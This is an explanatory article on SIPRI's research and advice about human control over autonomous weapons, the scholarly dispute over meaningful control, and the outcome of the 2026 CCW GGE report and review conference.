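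Speed is a strong argument for relying on technology. A contributor to War on the Rocks, a website about defence, argues that leaving humans out of the loop sometimes works better than keeping them in, as when ships defend themselves at superhuman speed. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* instead proposes designing and using weapons at a speed that people can follow. This is usually possible with a loitering munition, but not when a ship has only seconds to stop a missile.

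Better sensors cannot determine how much civilian harm is too much, but someone who favours technology could reply that the commander can decide this before launch. Boulanin and colleagues partly agree. They accept that a user may sometimes assume that everything matching a profile will be a lawful target, as with incoming missiles or warships. How long such a judgement stays valid, and in what surroundings, remains in dispute.

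This dispute depends on whether the law requires only that attacks spare civilians from excessive harm, which a good enough machine could achieve, or requires a person to weigh that harm. The rules on precautions support the second reading because they place duties on the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks. However, they do not specify how close to the moment of impact those people must exercise their judgement. Both camps accepted the three kinds of control as a minimum for now, so the dispute matters less for today's weapons than for whether states could relax the controls later.

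### Has control already weakened?

Ingvild Bode, a political scientist at the University of Southern Denmark, thinks human control began eroding long ago. She and Tom Watts examined 28 air defence systems and several accidents, and they conclude that over decades of using such systems, governments have tacitly come to accept a human supervisor who has a few seconds to veto what the system does. They fear that this habit will undermine any standard diplomats write in Geneva.

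Their criticism applies to the 2020 framework, in which Boulanin and colleagues suggest that when one kind of control is weak, the others can compensate. Bode and Watts reply that air defences already operate with controlled parameters and in controlled environments, yet their operators still lose meaningful control. They consider human-machine interaction decisive. They want a treaty to require that operators understand the situation, how the system chooses targets and where it tends to fail, and that they be able to question the system's choices.

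The shooting down of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran in January 2020 illustrates their concern. An Iranian crew operating a Tor-M1 missile system had heard repeated warnings of incoming cruise missiles. They could not reach their superiors, had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data, and killed 176 people. But Bode and Watts think the system was probably in manual mode, so the case is better evidence of the dangers of haste and poor information than of autonomy. It also shows that a person can make the final decision without having much control over it.

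Accidents cannot show how often supervision succeeds, and an unspoken norm is hard to prove. The accidents also cast doubt on the claim that the environments were under control. The Vincennes was fighting close to an airport that airliners used, and Flight 752 was in a civilian air corridor while Iran's air defences were on their highest alert. Closing the airspace would have saved both planes, whatever the operators understood. This supports the SIPRI and ICRC view that control over the environment matters greatly. But the operators' few seconds did nothing to make up for the lack of that control, which supports Bode and Watts's argument.

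The concern now extends to offensive weapons. In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, Bode cites reports that Ukraine uses loitering munitions that attack without human approval in the last stage of flight, though a person may still have chosen the target. Bode later led a project, from June 2024 to December 2025, on practices that could strengthen human control. SIPRI's Alexander Blanchard took part, and the Center for War Studies (2026) in Odense published work from the project that January.

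## What have Boulanin and SIPRI advised states to do, and what came of it?

Boulanin's first advice on autonomous weapons came in a November 2015 SIPRI paper on how governments could carry out legal reviews of new weapons as weapons became more autonomous. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether using it would break international law in some or all circumstances.

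The reviewers, often military lawyers advised by engineers and doctors, ask whether a treaty already bans the weapon, as one bans blinding lasers, and whether the weapon is indiscriminate by nature or causes unnecessary suffering. They may approve it, reject it, or approve it with conditions, such as use only at sea. They can measure a rifle's accuracy and study the wounds it causes, but for an autonomous weapon they have to predict how software will behave in places where nobody has tested it, and a later update may invalidate their conclusions.

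Boulanin wanted governments to share their review methods, since few were known to conduct reviews. In December 2017 he and Verbruggen published a compendium of national procedures. But reviews alone are a weak safeguard, because Article 36 does not oblige governments to publish their findings and no outside body checks them. A review also deals with a weapon's expected use, so a commander cannot rely on it to determine whether a particular attack is lawful.

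### What to discuss, and what to agree on

The 2017 survey ended with seven recommendations for the GGE, most of them about how to hold the discussion. Boulanin and Verbruggen advised delegates to discuss autonomy in weapon systems generally rather than try to define LAWS as a separate category. They also wanted the group to stop concentrating on "full" autonomy and look at how autonomy was already changing human control. They asked delegates to consider swarms and intelligence processing as well as targeting, and to get a realistic picture of machine learning. They suggested using case studies to tie the legal and ethical arguments to real weapons, and learning from the makers of aircraft, cars and civilian robots how they test autonomous machines.

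Their last recommendation was that any controls should not hold back civilian innovation. The survey found that the parts of a crude autonomous weapon are on open sale, so a government that follows this advice has to regulate finished weapons and their use rather than the parts.

By 2020 SIPRI and the ICRC were advising states on the content of possible rules. Boulanin and colleagues made five recommendations:

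1. States should work out how measures for human control apply in practice.
2. Those measures should inform any limits that states agree on, and the limits should set duties for people instead of relying on technological fixes.
3. States should clarify where IHL already constrains autonomous weapons and where they need new rules, standards or guidance.
4. Anything new should build on IHL and existing military practice. It would probably work best as limits on specific types of weapon and on how and where armies use them, together with requirements for human supervision.
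5. Armed forces should consider human control when they research, develop and buy weapons.

The fourth comes closest to a proposal for a treaty, but a military manual could contain the same limits.

### What the law already requires

SIPRI took up the third recommendation itself. In June 2020 it held a series of online discussions with legal and military experts, and a year later Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac published their report on IHL. They concluded that a state can use an autonomous weapon lawfully only if people can reliably foresee its effects, limit them as the law requires, and trace what happened back to whoever was responsible. A weapon whose behaviour nobody can sufficiently foresee would therefore most likely be unlawful even without a new treaty.

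They also found that IHL provides no general answer on how much people must be involved, so it does not settle the dispute over whether it is enough for a weapon's effects to be lawful. They broke that dispute into narrower questions about who must do what to comply, and when and where.

Suppose a programmer writes a target profile for armoured vehicles, an intelligence officer reports a year later that a valley contains no civilians, and a commander launches the weapon the next morning. Governments may agree that "human responsibility" applies but disagree about whether the commander alone bears it. They may also disagree about whether the commander can rely on the previous day's assessment, or on a value judgement the programmer built into the software.

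Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac recommended that governments answer such questions, share their practical experience, and explain their ethical assumptions. These assumptions matter because a state that values human agency for its own sake would keep human supervision however good the machines became. They add that this view might justify rules on other military technology.

Marta Bo, Bruun and Boulanin examined accountability in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022). A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even if no individual meant to break the law. Convicting a person of a war crime is harder, because prosecutors generally have to prove intent, and lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough. In the Vincennes case, for example, the United States agreed in 1996 to pay 61.8 million dollars to the families of the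 airliner's victims, without admitting legal liability, but nobody had faced prosecution.

Human Rights Watch fears that autonomous weapons would make such outcomes normal, and in 2015 it cited this "accountability gap" to argue for a ban. Bo and her colleagues draw the more limited conclusion that governments need to make duties clear in advance and ensure that investigators can reconstruct what each person did, because otherwise a court can't decide who failed in a duty.

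### Two tiers, and a route through procurement

In August 2024 Bruun examined the two-tier approach, which would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, such as those whose effects users cannot control, and restrict the rest. The restrictions would resemble the controls in the 2020 report. States disagree most about whether the prohibitions should go beyond existing law and include weapons that target people.

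Blanchard and Goussac's paper on multilateral policy followed in September 2025. That month, a large group of states jointly said for the first time that they were ready to negotiate. Brazil, speaking for 42 countries, told the GGE that the group's draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). By August 2026, more than 70 states, including 66 CCW members, had taken this position, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), as the Campaign now calls itself.

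In their February 2026 report on procurement, Goussac and Boulanin advise governments to build their legal obligations and political promises into their rules for buying military AI. Many governments are rewriting these rules to acquire it faster, and each can follow the advice without waiting for the others. When a government buys a weapon, it specifies how operators will interact with it, conducts the legal review and checks that the system works. But this approach depends on the buyer, and a government in a hurry may treat the legal review as one more delay to remove.

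Goussac presented the findings on 3 March 2026 at a briefing that SIPRI and Canada's defence department organised alongside the GGE meeting. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the event on its page for the meeting.

### What the GGE agreed in September 2026

The GGE adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch, told a preparatory meeting the following week that the report describes what a lethal autonomous weapon is, affirms that IHL applies, requires control and human judgement, and lists measures to reduce risk and preserve accountability. His speech is in the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

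The description of the weapon took years to draft. The CCW GGE on LAWS's draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), covers a system that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks. A system still fits this description if a person sets the target parameters beforehand.

On the last day the chair, In den Bosch, explained how to read the final version, according to the United Nations transcript. A system is judged by what it can do, whatever its designers intended as its main purpose. On that reading, Israel's Harop would be included even though it can also run with a human in the loop. The chair also distinguished between a particular enemy formation that planners have picked out and a class of targets within which the weapon chooses. Britain's Brimstone, sent to search an area for armoured vehicles, would be choosing within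 a class.

The report contains the two-tier approach in outline, and France told the preparatory meeting that the report confirmed it. But Türkiye had joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new legal obligations, and that "control" and "human judgment" set no standard beyond existing IHL.

Other governments regretted omissions from the text. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Nicole van Rooijen, director of Stop Killer Robots, accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text. France and the United States said that the group still had to deal with legal reviews of modified systems, one of the difficulties autonomy creates for Article 36.

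### How much of this came from SIPRI?

SIPRI also borrowed from the GGE. The GGE adopted its 11 guiding principles in 2019, before the SIPRI and ICRC report came out, and Boulanin and colleagues cited four of them as evidence of an emerging consensus. In 2021 Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac used the GGE's phrase "type and degree of human–machine interaction" to avoid the dispute over whether to say "control" or "judgment".

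The 2017 survey did come before the principles, and one principle, that policies should not hamper the peaceful use of autonomous technology, resembles its advice on civilian innovation. But governments with large technology industries had little need of SIPRI's advice to support that principle. Another principle restates the duty to review new weapons, which was already four decades old when Boulanin wrote about it.

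Contact with the negotiators is easier to document. Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski, who chaired the GGE in 2019, is listed as a participant in the Stockholm workshop on human control that June. In August the group added a principle on human-machine interaction to the ten it had drawn up the year before. The workshop may have contributed to this, but delegates had already been discussing the subject in Geneva, so the timing shows only that SIPRI had an opportunity to influence the group.

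The link with the ICRC is closer. In May 2021 the ICRC called for restrictions that follow the three kinds of control in the 2020 report almost point by point, from limits on targets to human supervision. The ICRC's Neil Davison co-wrote that report. But the ICRC had already submitted its own paper on human control to the CCW in November 2018, so SIPRI may have helped develop the ICRC's thinking without being its source.

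The GGE's final text departs from SIPRI's advice in several places. It defines a category of weapon, which Boulanin and Verbruggen had advised against, though it does so by the functions a weapon can perform, as the American and ICRC definitions already did. The text also keeps the word "lethal", which Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac consider misleading because whether a weapon kills depends on how people use it. Panama regretted that the text lacked practical guidance on applying human judgement and control and left out ethical considerations. SIPRI had asked states to work on both subjects in 2020 and 2021.

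One piece of SIPRI's advice has become normal practice. During the GGE's last session, UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, ran four workshops in which delegates applied IHL to realistic scenarios, much like the case studies SIPRI recommended in 2017. UNIDIR may have arrived at the idea independently. SIPRI submitted none of the working papers that UNODA lists for 2026. It held a briefing that March, so delegates could hear its advice, but that is weaker evidence of influence than a government changing its position.

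### How far SIPRI goes, and who disagrees

SIPRI holds that autonomy in weapons must be limited and that human control should be the basis of any limits states agree on. It does not tell states whether to put those limits in a treaty. The 2020 and 2021 reports state that they do not prejudge the policy response, and the 2020 report allows for "rules, standards or best practices".

In 2021, less than a year after the joint report, the ICRC went further and called for new binding rules that would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those designed or used to attack people, and restrict all others. Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots also want a treaty with prohibitions and restrictions, based on a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force.

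Campaigners can object that, in a body that works by consensus, SIPRI's restraint lets a government that wants no treaty cite every unanswered question as a reason for more talks, while armies go on fielding the weapons. Austria made a similar point about the GGE in September 2026, when it warned that another mandate merely to deliberate would not settle the outstanding issues.

Boulanin and his colleagues could reply that negotiators would face the same questions anyway, because a treaty that required human control without explaining it would let each government decide what the term meant. That was a good reason to do the work of 2020 and 2021, but it is a weaker reason to delay negotiations now that states have a text, since the remaining gaps exist largely because some governments did not want them filled.

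Russia, by contrast, told the preparatory meeting that it sees no convincing case for restrictions beyond existing law, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. It added that autonomous weapons could help armies comply with the law. If SIPRI is right that a weapon whose effects cannot be foreseen is most likely already unlawful, Russia could ask what a new rule would add.

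According to the 2021 report, governments that all promise to obey IHL disagree about what it requires of the person who launches the weapon. Two of them could field the same weapon with very different supervision, each convinced that it was acting lawfully. This is a reason not to leave the matter entirely to each government, which would make the disagreement permanent. It does not establish that a treaty is necessary, because armies live with disputed readings of many rules and shared guidance might narrow this dispute.

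The United States takes a position between these two. It told the same meeting that the group should keep clarifying how IHL applies, and proposed that states voluntarily exchange information on their practice. The 2021 report had recommended much the same exchange, so governments that oppose a mandate to negotiate a treaty can use SIPRI's advice, as can governments that want such a mandate.

### The review conference of November 2026

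The CCW's 128 member states had to decide what to do with the GGE's text at their review conference in Geneva. Deen (2026) reports in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged them to move towards negotiating a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". In 2023, Guterres and the ICRC's president had called on states to conclude such a treaty by the end of 2026.

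Nearly 100 countries spoke in favour of negotiating binding rules, according to a news report reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). The United States and others opposed a mandate to negotiate them. Early on 21 November, the conference agreed on a compromise that extends the talks for two more years. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes it as a commitment, weakened by Russia's opposition, to develop regulations by 2028. The agreement leaves open whether those regulations will be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

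The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, called the result a significant step forward because states may now begin drafting an instrument. Stop Killer Robots called it the lowest common denominator, and the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The new mandate does go further than the previous one, which covered only "elements" of an instrument. But the draft could still become a voluntary code, which is far from what most member states had asked for.

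Supporters of a treaty have a much larger majority in the UN General Assembly, where no single state can block a resolution. In December 2023 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4. In October 2026, 163 states supported a new one, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. These resolutions are not binding, but the same majority could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as governments did with anti-personnel mines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined the mine treaty. South Africa, which wants to negotiate binding rules, argued in September for keeping the negotiations in the CCW, where states with different security interests and military capabilities meet.
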